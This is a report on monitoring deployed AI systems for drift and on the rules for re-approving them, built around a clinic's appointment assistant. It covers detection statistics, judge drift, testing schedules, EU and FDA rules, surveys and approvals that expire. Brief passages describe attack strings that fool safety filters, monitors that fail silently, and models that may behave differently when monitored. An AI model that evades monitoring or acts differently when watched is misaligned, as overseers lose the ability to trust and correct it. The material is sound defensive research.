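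In Li's experiments, the e-process raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. It detected a slight change, the switch to a newer and more lenient version of the judge, in 97% of streams from one dataset and 83% from the other. A test closely related to CUSUM, which Li had first calibrated on unchanged streams, also kept false alarms low but detected the same change in only 8% and 40% of streams, respectively.

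Averages over all traffic can also hide a local problem. Li's monitor detected a mild drop in quality in a single topic when it tracked each topic separately, but never when it pooled all topics, at any of three sampling rates. The clinic should therefore keep a separate count of violations for requests from third parties.

### Telling a changed system from a changed judge

If the scores get worse, the system or the judge may have changed. Li distinguishes these two cases with an anchor set of old answers that people have already scored.

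1. Before monitoring starts, people score 200 answers, and the operator sets them aside.
2. After every five live answers, the current judge scores one of the 200 again.
3. One e-process watches the live scores, and another watches the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchors.
4. If the anchor alarm goes off, and does so no more than 300 answers after any live alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the live alarm goes off, or the anchor alarm comes later than that, the verdict is that the system changed.

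The anchor answers and their human scores never change, so a real shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge. To test this, Li switched the judge to a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered the live scores as though the system had got worse. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistants' answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs the system had got worse too, but the method still reported only the change in the judge. An operator who gets that result therefore has to restore the judge and then check the system again.

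The judge also has to score anchors often enough. With only 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 live answers, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on assistants' answers. Only the judge had changed in these runs, but the method got them wrong because the live alarm went off long before the anchor alarm.

A fixed anchor set can't catch every problem with a judge. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, describe how an unchanged judge's scores can stop matching human ratings because the conversations it scores have changed. A judge that was reliable on receptionists' questions may be poor at judging conversations with patients at home, yet give January's anchors the same scores as before. In tests on online-shopping conversations, Kleinkop and colleagues could restore agreement after such a shift by rewriting the judge's instructions.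 But no method or schedule was best in every setting, and the experiment had human ratings for every message, which few operators could afford.

A cheaper method is to have people label a fresh sample regularly. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service in which people review about 300 explanations a week, with extra weight on the newest titles. It compares how much the LLM judge disagrees with the reviewers to how much the reviewers disagree with each other. This is a sensible standard because no judge can fully agree with people who disagree among themselves. The judge's disagreement stayed within the reviewers' range throughout a large online trial, so the operators never had to adjust the judge.

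### Watching a classifier's scores

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) evaluated a sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the unlabelled scores that a safety filter gives to incoming text.

1. Save the filter's scores for 100 or 200 ordinary inputs.
2. Keep the same number of the most recent scores.
3. For every possible score, compare the share of saved scores at or below it with the share of recent scores at or below it, and find the largest gap.
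4. Raise an alarm if that gap exceeds a threshold that unchanged streams rarely reached.

Leong ran this test 800 times with four filters and five kinds of change. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 different ones, mostly harmful. Every run raised an alarm at some point. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm came after the change and a matching unchanged stream raised no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 inputs. Averages for each combination of filter and change ranged from 24 to 94 inputs, so a delay measured on one filter may not apply to another.

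False alarms occurred in 2% to 9.5% of unchanged streams, depending on the filter. Each of those streams had only 500 inputs, while a deployed service may receive 2,000 requests a week.

The test was also fairly easy, because all the traffic changed at once from harmless to mostly harmful. In a simulation where only some of it changed, the sliding-window test detected the new prompts in at least 80% of streams only once they made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM did so at 4%, after about 930 inputs. But on varied harmless traffic, one run of CUSUM raised false alarms in every stream and another in only about 7%, and Leong did not resolve the difference.

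Varied traffic also raised the false-alarm rate of the sliding-window test, from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from several sources, including code and creative writing. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. The clinic would therefore have to calibrate such a test on its own requests, and recalibrate it after opening the assistant to patients.

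Monitoring a filter's scores is little help when an attack fools the filter itself. Leong used 22 harmful prompts with added strings of text that made one filter score them as safe. The monitor on that filter missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because their scores looked like those of ordinary prompts. Comparing that filter with a second one worked better. On a larger set of 49 such attacks, the two filters disagreed strongly enough to raise an alarm on 37.

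### When the correction fails silently

After an alarm, Leong's system attempts a correction. For each input, it outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and it reweights old examples to match the new traffic, much as Priye and colleagues did for their gate. To find the weights, it trains a small program to tell old inputs from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text inside the filter. Old examples that resemble new traffic should get more weight.

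For three of the four filters, the small program could perfectly distinguish old examples from new traffic. It therefore treated every old example as completely unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight. Equal weights change almost nothing, so the correction had no useful effect, and the system gave no sign of the failure.

The likely cause is that each embedding holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, while the program had only a few hundred examples, so it can nearly always find some combination of numbers that separates the two groups. Compressing each embedding to 32 numbers helped. On a collection of real jailbreak prompts, written to get round a model's safety training, it raised the share of label sets containing the right label from 55.5% to 88.5% for one filter and from 69.0% to 89.5% for another.

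These gains may not carry over to ordinary traffic. All the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the right answers had changed along with the inputs. Reweighting is not designed to handle a change in the right answers.

### A change that confidence scores miss

The main change at the clinic was that a familiar kind of request became more common. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on this kind of change, using small language models that choose from a list of options, such as news topics. Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 more, some or all from a shifted source. To change the frequencies, the researchers made some news topics 10 or 100 times as common as others.

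| Detector | New subject matter | Changed topic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence (CUSUM) | 97–98% | 0% |
| Distance of embeddings from usual inputs (CUSUM) | 97–98% | 0% |
| Frequencies of predicted labels | 94–97% | 95–99% |

The figures are the shares of streams in which each detector raised an alarm when all the later items came from the shifted source. The detectors based on confidence and embeddings missed the change in frequencies because each news story still looked ordinary and the model's confidence in its answers stayed the same. The detector that worked is a chi-squared test, which compares how often the model chose each label in its last 50 decisions with the usual numbers. It needed about 36 items to detect the change. When only half the later items came from the shifted source, it still detected 80% to 86% of the changes.

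The method's false-alarm rate was 6% for one model and 10% for the other, above the 5% that Saeed and colleagues had aimed for. The frequencies changed abruptly and by a large factor, so a gradual rise in one kind of request would be harder to detect.

The clinic could run a similar test by having a program label each request as routine or from a third party. A block of 50 requests would contain an average of about 0.5 third-party requests in January and about ten in June. An alarm set to go off at five or more would do so in about one block in 7,000 with January's mix of requests and in 98% of blocks with June's. The clinic could therefore notice the nursing-home families after 50 requests, long before the weekly sample of 200 was likely to reveal any extra violations.

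But the alarm would go off just as fast if the assistant handled those families perfectly. In the news experiment, the larger model's accuracy was 91.4% on its usual mix of tasks, 91.3% with the moderate change in topics and 87.4% with the extreme one. The usual mix included other tasks, so this is only a rough comparison. An alarm of this kind should therefore prompt testers to revalidate the assistant on new cases drawn from the new mix, but it is a poor reason to switch the assistant off. None of the three detectors would catch Mr Novak's change of doctor.

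### How often to pay for a test

Programs can watch these signals all the time, but human judgement costs money. Zhang and Esposito, whose study of job interviews supplied the estimate of drift, also give a formula for how often to pay for it. It needs three numbers:

- *c* is the cost of one evaluation.
- *q* is the drift rate, the variance of the system's unexplained movement in one week.
- *k* is the loss weight, the weekly cost of each unit of variance in the operator's estimate.

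The variance of the estimate is close to zero right after a large evaluation and grows by *q* a week, so it averages *qh*/2 over an interval of *h* weeks. The average weekly cost is therefore

*c*/*h* + *kqh*/2.

Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*h*² + *kq*/2, is zero, which gives

*h* = √(2*c*/(*kq*)).

Suppose an evaluation costs $600 and *q* is 0.0074, the estimate for the interview agent. Let *k* be $10,000, so an estimate wrong by 0.2 standard deviations costs $400 a week. These costs are invented, because Zhang and Esposito had no figures for *c* or *k*. The best interval is then √(1,200/74), or about four weeks. An evaluation that costs four times as much should happen half as often.

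The time between tests does not have to be exact. Testing and uncertainty together cost about $300 a week when tests are four weeks apart, and only about 25% more when they are eight weeks apart. The uncertainty in *q* matters more, because the best time between tests ranges from about two weeks to more than eight across the 95% interval for *q*.

The formula assumes that the system drifts gradually, whereas the interview agent changed in a few steps. Assuming steps instead gives a similar interval in this case. Suppose that harmful steps happen at random, *r* times a week on average, and that each one costs *L* a week until the next evaluation finds it. The average delay is half the interval *h*, so the weekly cost is *c*/*h* + *rLh*/2 and the best interval is √(2*c*/(*rL*)). With one step every six months and a loss of $2,000 a week, the best interval is again about four weeks.

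Steps cause more trouble when an operator estimates the drift rate. A few months of data may contain one step or none. With none, the estimate of *q* can be close to zero, and the formula then gives a very low testing frequency. Its results are reliable only to the extent that the next few months resemble the last few.

The operator also knows the dates of many steps in advance. Zhang and Esposito recommend running a routine evaluation after each release and using the formula only for movement that the change log doesn't explain. The clinic could likewise rerun its probes whenever the record system is updated or someone replaces a rule in the folder, and keep the four-week schedule for everything else.

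### Logs, graders and repairs

These methods are of little use unless the clinic can find out what changed. For each answer, the clinic's log should record the versions of the model, prompt and code, the settings, the tool definitions and replies, the retrieved passages and notes, and who asked. A list of software releases is not enough, as the unexplained step in the interview agent showed. The log will contain patients' data, so the clinic has to protect it as carefully as it protects patients' records.

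The graders also have to stay comparable. Human reviewers need overlapping assignments, as at micro1. An AI judge needs a pinned version, fixed settings and a check that it is returning scores. Leong found that reasoning models used as monitors can fail without any error message. If the operator sets a low limit on output length, the model uses it up on reasoning before reaching a score, and the monitoring code then records a default value.

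With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens to score half of a set of simple harmless prompts, but about 117 for harmful prompts with an attack string added. A limit that passes a quick check on harmless text could therefore disable the monitor on harmful prompts, where it matters most.

Finally, someone has to be able to act on the results. Zhang and Esposito prove that in their model, an evaluation has no value if the operator would make the same repairs whatever the result. At micro1, findings arrived far more often than releases, and no entry in the company's change log mentions an evaluation finding. The company may have been unable to make repairs as fast as findings arrived, though a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

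An operator can also respond to an alarm without repairing anything. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests that the operator could call in human review, switch to a fallback system or suspend a single feature. It adds that old guarantees may have to lapse until someone has rebuilt them for the new conditions.

Automatically answering fewer questions after an alarm is less reliable. Saeed and colleagues had their system do this to keep errors below 10% of its answers. On general-knowledge questions, the share of streams that exceeded this limit fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On requests to a virtual assistant, many of which fitted none of the options, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model.

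The clinic runs its own model, so no vendor will intervene. A receptionist who learns of an alarm could delete the March note or stop the assistant from answering questions about relatives, while routine bookings continue. If nobody on duty has permission to do either, the assistant will keep revealing appointments at the same rate as before the alarm.

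## What regulators require and what organisations do

The clinic has good reasons to monitor its assistant, but nothing so far has required it to. Several laws require organisations to test an AI system before using it, and some also specify when they must test it again. Most of those require a new test when the maker or operator does something to the system, so a change in its users, documents, tools or memory may not trigger one.

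### When European law requires a new assessment

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort emergency patients or screen job applicants. The provider is the organisation that develops such a system and sells it or puts it into use, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

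Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change to the system after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose. The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider has documented.

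The clinic's assistant is probably not high-risk, because answering questions from the front desk isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the clinic also used it to sort emergency callers, which is on the list, the Act's wording would apply roughly as follows.

| Change at the clinic | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home families grow to 20% of requests | No | Nobody has changed the system |
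| Patients start to use the assistant on the website | Probably | The documents described a tool for receptionists, so the intended purpose has changed |
| Someone saves a spreadsheet of unpaid bills in the folder | Unclear | The clinic expected staff to add documents, but not billing data |
| The record system starts to return the reason for a visit | Unclear | Nobody planned the change, but it happened in a connected program |
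| The assistant saves the note about Mrs Ortiz's daughter | Probably not | Saving notes is a planned function |
| Mr Novak moves to another doctor | No | Nobody has changed the system |

The two unclear cases depend on where the provider drew the boundary of the system in its documents, just as they did for the certificate. They also depend on which requirements are at stake. The Act refers to its own requirements, not the clinic's, so a leak of appointment details counts only if it shows that the system falls short on, say, accuracy or security. (Data-protection law covers the leak itself.)

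The arrival of the nursing-home families, the change that raised the violation rate most, therefore does not trigger a new assessment. The Act deals with such changes through monitoring. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life, and Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system, inform the provider of risks and stop using the system if the risks are serious enough. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A clinic that kept them for only six months could delete January's logs in July, when it needed them for a comparison.

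These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments in 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A high-risk system in use before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. Other organisations that install a system early and do not significantly change its design could therefore run it outside the rules for years, however much its surroundings change.

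Developers of the most capable models who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to update their risk reports if people start to use a model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way. However, a developer can see only the use that passes through its own service, so it would not know how a clinic uses a model that runs on the clinic's own server.

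Medical devices in the EU also fall under the Medical Devices Regulation. Mirto and colleagues point out that its post-release surveillance duties are binding, but the official guidance on combining them with the AI Act is not.

### Planned and unplanned change in American medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device agree some later changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life is still a non-binding draft.

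Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans, and its plan lets the maker retrain it for new types of scanner. If a hospital starts to admit much younger patients, the maker has changed nothing, so the plan does not apply. The ordinary rule does not apply either, because it requires a new application when the maker significantly changes a device or its intended use. The plan could still speed up a repair if it allowed the maker to recalibrate the program, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

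Incident reports are one way to notice that a medical device has stopped meeting its safety requirements. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Reporting works well for a pump that stops, but less well for a program that has started to miss one stroke in ten instead of one in twenty, because each missed stroke looks like an ordinary late diagnosis.

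Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets the FDA order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on sale. But *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a think-tank paper (Coleman, 2025), reports that the agency considers this authority limited and has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

So far, the FDA has mostly responded with a request for public comment and a research programme, neither of which creates a duty for anyone. The request, made in September 2025, asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the subjects included ways to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes the research programme,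 which covers detecting changes in a device's inputs and finding out why its performance has changed.

A new contract may produce better data. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a health care safety nonprofit, announced that the FDA had hired it to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of American hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards, and that hospitals can join until March 2027. More than 1,600 authorised AI devices are on the market, and data from the group could reveal a decline in performance that no single hospital has enough patients to detect. But the data would come only from hospitals that volunteered, which may monitor their devices better than most.

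Devices built on generative AI, including language models, have no specific guidance yet. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on them, which *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation* (Edwards, 2026) describes as a request for feedback. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency plans to draft advice on generative AI over the coming year and to finalise its guidance on AI devices.

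According to Pennic (2026) in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, the discussion paper proposes to rank devices by how independently the software acts and how badly an error could hurt a patient. These two scales can help decide how closely to examine a device, but they don't determine how soon to examine it again, because two equally dangerous devices can work in surroundings that change at very different speeds.

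None of this is likely to cover the clinic's assistant, because American law doesn't count software for a health care facility's administrative support as a medical device. Banking has a similar gap. Supervisors have long expected banks to validate models before use and monitor them afterwards, but Srivastava (2026) notes in *R-BED* that the April 2026 guidance, which replaced the older rules, excludes generative and agentic AI.

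Two privacy rules that predate language models fit the clinic better. The security rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires clinics to evaluate their safeguards periodically and when environmental or operational changes affect the security of patients' electronic data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to review its assessment of a risky use of personal data when the risk changes. Both rules could cover the website launch, the new tool output and perhaps the nursing-home families. But neither specifies a test, a sample size or an acceptable violation rate, so a clinic could comply by writing a short review without measuring what the assistant does.

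### What practitioners report

It is harder to find out what organisations do than what the rules require. The best overview comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sorted the results into six kinds of monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4).

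| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | An obstacle that participants or papers named |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare with are late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Operators know little about who the users are |
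| Security | Where attacks and misuse could succeed | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Nobody has agreed on how to measure benefits |

Some obstacles affected every kind of monitoring. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, monitoring cost too much and qualified staff were hard to hire. One said that getting approval for a field study took months, even for research exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. Others complained that they could not work out how to monitor new features as fast as vendors released them.

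Another problem was that no single organisation has all the information. A model's developer doesn't know how customers use the model unless the customers monitor their use and share the results. The law may prevent them from sharing activity logs, which can contain personal data. For instance, the log that would explain the leak about Mrs Ortiz contains the details that the clinic should have kept private.

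The workshops left basic questions open, including who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation. One participant also asked who could act on anything that was found.

A smaller survey suggests that many hospitals would struggle to say whether anyone has found errors in their AI systems' outputs. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. About 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

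These surveys can't show how common the problems are. The two smaller NIST workshops were invitation-only, with 33 and 26 people, and the largest drew 157 people who were already interested in monitoring. About 84 of those 157 identified as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors (some chose several roles). Rao and colleagues worked from notes and counted how often a subject came up, not how many organisations monitor their systems or how well. ECRI's percentages are of people, not AI outputs, so they don't measure any system's error rate. Neither survey tested whether removing an obstacle would lower a violation rate.

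The mapping study by Mirto and colleagues found that only 14 of 262 papers dealt mainly with validity over time. One person did all the screening. The study included only papers about software that works through several steps, which rules out most of the long hospital literature on ageing prediction models. The papers also had to appear by March 2026, so the study excludes later measurements of changing tools. The low count therefore shows that few researchers had focused mainly on validity over time in agents, not that little is known about how systems age.

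### Approvals that expire

Few rules reopen an approval when a system's surroundings change, so several researchers have proposed approvals that don't last indefinitely. The simplest version is an expiry date. In R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90 to 365 days, depending on how much harm a system could do and how well its safeguards have been tested. If the harm would be irreversible, such as a leak of private data, the maximum is 180 days even when the safeguards have been verified.

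An expiry date works even if nobody notices a change, and an auditor can check it quickly. However, the system can keep breaking requirements until the approval expires. If the nursing-home families start to phone on a random day, a 90-day approval has on average 45 days left. At June's violation rate and 2,000 requests a week, the assistant would break a requirement about 80 times before the next test, or more than 300 times with a 365-day approval. The new test also has to use current requests, notes and documents.

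A decay curve replaces the date with a gradual loss of trust. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, applies one to agents that handle money. An agent earns scores in a test, and the scores determine how much it may spend. If its score was *R* on the day of the test, then *t* weeks later it counts as

*R* × e^(−*λt*),

where *λ* is the decay rate. The agent loses its permission once this falls below a threshold *θ*, which happens after ln(*R*/*θ*)/*λ* weeks.

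Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and *λ* is 0.02. An agent that scored 0.95 keeps its permission for about 15 weeks, while one that scored 0.75 keeps it for between three and four weeks. With a fixed threshold, the curve is only a way to calculate an expiry date. The date comes sooner for an agent that barely passed, which is sensible.

The calculation depends on *λ*, but Baxi gives no value for it. Halving *λ* doubles every calculated period. An exponential curve falls fastest at the start and then slows, although Baxi writes that the decay starts slowly and then speeds up. In the example, the better agent's score drops by 0.019 in the first week and by only 0.007 in the fiftieth.

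Srivastava and Sah use the same curve for confidence in old evidence, but call it an illustration and note that real evidence often loses its value in jumps. They want organisations to measure how fast their evidence goes out of date and to schedule new tests at that rate instead of on fixed dates. The interview agent changed in a few steps, which supports their doubts about a smooth curve. When a system changes in steps, confidence based on a smooth curve falls too early in the months between steps and far too late after a step.

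Baxi adds random audits, which become more likely the longer an agent goes without one. The chance of an audit in a given week is 1 − e^(−*μs*), where *s* is the number of weeks since the last one. With *μ* at 0.05, that is about 5% in the first week and 39% in the tenth. The chance of at least one audit in the first five weeks is slightly better than even. Nobody can prepare for an audit on an unknown date. But Baxi's audits draw on general collections of test questions, so they could easily miss a bad note or a new document at one clinic. Baxi acknowledges that the audits are also expensive and that the scheme still needs testing in practice.

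### Retesting after an event

R-BED combines its expiry dates with a register of evidence. For every test result that an approval relies on, the register records what the result is supposed to show, the system's exact set-up at the time, the operating conditions, an owner and a review date. It also lists the components the result depends on and whether each is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, someone classifies the change as patch, minor or major and looks up the consequence.

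| Size of the change | If the component is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Staff review the result | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Minor | Staff repeat the test | Staff review the result | Nothing happens |
| Major | The result becomes invalid | Staff repeat the test | Staff review the result |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If staff have to repeat the test, the organisation can rely on the old result only until a deadline, and not for new decisions. The organisation can no longer use an invalid result as evidence. If the approval depended on that result, whoever granted the approval has to reconsider it.

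Srivastava illustrates this with an invented agent that answers customers and issues refunds. A major change of model invalidates the evidence that the agent can't complete refunds above its limit. The organisation must also review a monitoring drill and retest a third result. A fourth result, on how quickly staff detect a problem, stays valid because it doesn't depend on the model. The main advantage of the register is that the organisation doesn't have to repeat every test after every change.

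The clinic could list its record system's appointment tool in the register as critical to its evidence on confidentiality, so that even a patch would require a review. The reviewer could then see that appointments now included the reason for the visit. But this works only if someone reports the update, and the clinic might miss it because the tool's definition hadn't changed. The clinic would need the record system's vendor to announce changes in output, or a daily comparison of the tool's replies that reports changes automatically.

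Memory is harder to classify. Suppose each note the assistant saves counts as a patch. If the clinic lists memory as critical, staff must review the evidence after every note, perhaps dozens of times a day, but if it lists memory as only relevant, even five months of notes trigger no review. Srivastava recognises that the method doesn't model how small changes accumulate and recommends a limit on their total. The clinic could, for example, retest after every 500 notes, though nobody has established the right number.

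R-BED's list of components includes documents, tools and memory, but not users or the mix of requests, so requests from the nursing-home families would trigger nothing by default. But the register records the conditions of each test, so the clinic could add its own trigger, such as third parties making more than 5% of requests. The website launch is easier to cover because the clinic would know the date in advance.

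The register is only a proposal. Srivastava has written software that reproduces the refund example, but nobody has tested whether the method prevents harm, whether different people would class the same change in the same way, or how much work the records take in a large organisation. Someone could also easily misjudge the size of a change, as GitHub's change to a single default value shows, and a patch to one program can matter more than a major release of another.

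### Approvals that depend on live results

A third approach makes permission to operate depend on how the system is performing now. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digitally signed certificate for one system, in one place and for one purpose. It has an expiry date, and the issuer can suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a drift in the model's behaviour or a change in the rules. Hospitals and insurers could look up its status at any time, much as a web browser checks a website's certificate.

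To earn the certificate, a system needs a high enough score on each of five measures: risk, alignment, harm to outsiders, human control and the quality of its records. Where people's safety is at stake, even the low end of each score's margin of error must clear the threshold. This rule works only if a high score for risk or harm means there is little of it, but Saparning defines both the other way round. The digital signature proves that nobody has altered the evidence, but not that the right thing was measured.

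Live results can reveal a change without anyone having to predict its source. A judged sample of the clinic's answers could show the effect of the families, the March note and the new tool output, even if nobody had listed any of them in a register. R-BED also uses live results. For example, it suggests stopping the system after a serious harm until someone has reviewed the case.

This approach is difficult when violations are rare. Suppose the clinic's approval continues only while recent results show a violation rate of at most 0.1%. Showing that takes 3,000 answers in a row without a violation, or 15 weeks at 200 judged answers a week. An assistant with January's true rate of 0.05% meets the requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of producing such a run, so the clinic would usually have to switch it off.

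The rule could instead let the approval continue until the results show that the rate is too high. The clinic then keeps its good assistant, but June's assistant runs for about three weeks on average before the weekly sample triggers an alarm. Anyone who writes such a rule has to choose between the risk of stopping a good assistant and the risk of leaving a bad one running. Saparning's stricter test for safety-critical systems allows the first error.

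Withdrawing a system can also hurt people. ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, wants the FDA to compare an AI device with the care patients would otherwise get, which in some places means waiting for months. Pennic reports this as an argument about approval, but it applies equally to revocation. Revoking an approval overnight is safer if the operator has a fallback ready, such as receptionists who can look up appointments themselves.

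Relying on live results also gives operators a reason not to look hard, since an organisation that judges fewer answers finds fewer violations. R-BED addresses this by never counting a lack of reports from something nobody monitors as evidence of safety. It also requires evidence from outside the team that runs the system when the possible harm is serious. Both rules make sense, but an outside reviewer adds to the cost and needs access to private conversations.

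### Who does the monitoring, and at what cost

Suppose a person takes two minutes to judge an answer, the record system has six updates a year and, as before, 30% of requests involve an appointment. The clinic can then estimate the yearly work under each approach.

| Approach | What a person judges | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after 90 days | 3,000 new cases, four times | 400 |
| Retest after each update of the record system | 900 appointment cases, six times | 180 |
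| Live results | 200 answers every week | About 350 |

The second approach costs least here because it covers only one tool. Retesting after changes to the folder or the notes would add to that cost, as would keeping the register. An AI judge could reduce all three figures if a person checked the answers it flagged. An expiry date requires testers four times a year, while live monitoring requires someone every week, which is harder for a small clinic than for a hospital with its own technical staff.

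The American Hospital Association raised this problem with the FDA. It wants monitoring to concentrate on higher-risk devices and asks the agency to address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. Harvey (2026) argues in *Sharp focus* that oversight of medical AI in the UK, the EU and the US is moving from approval towards real-world use, and that this will benefit patients only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring.

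*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a brief in which the American Medical Association gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI*, Health Data Management, 2026).

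The AI Act's split between provider and deployer suits a product that one company sells and another uses. The clinic built its assistant itself, so it would be both, with no separate provider to report to. The vendor of the record system knows when the appointment tool's output will change, the clinic knows who is calling, and the developer of the model knows neither. The clinic can check its own callers and documents, but it needs a contract that obliges the vendor to announce changes to the appointment tool before they take effect.
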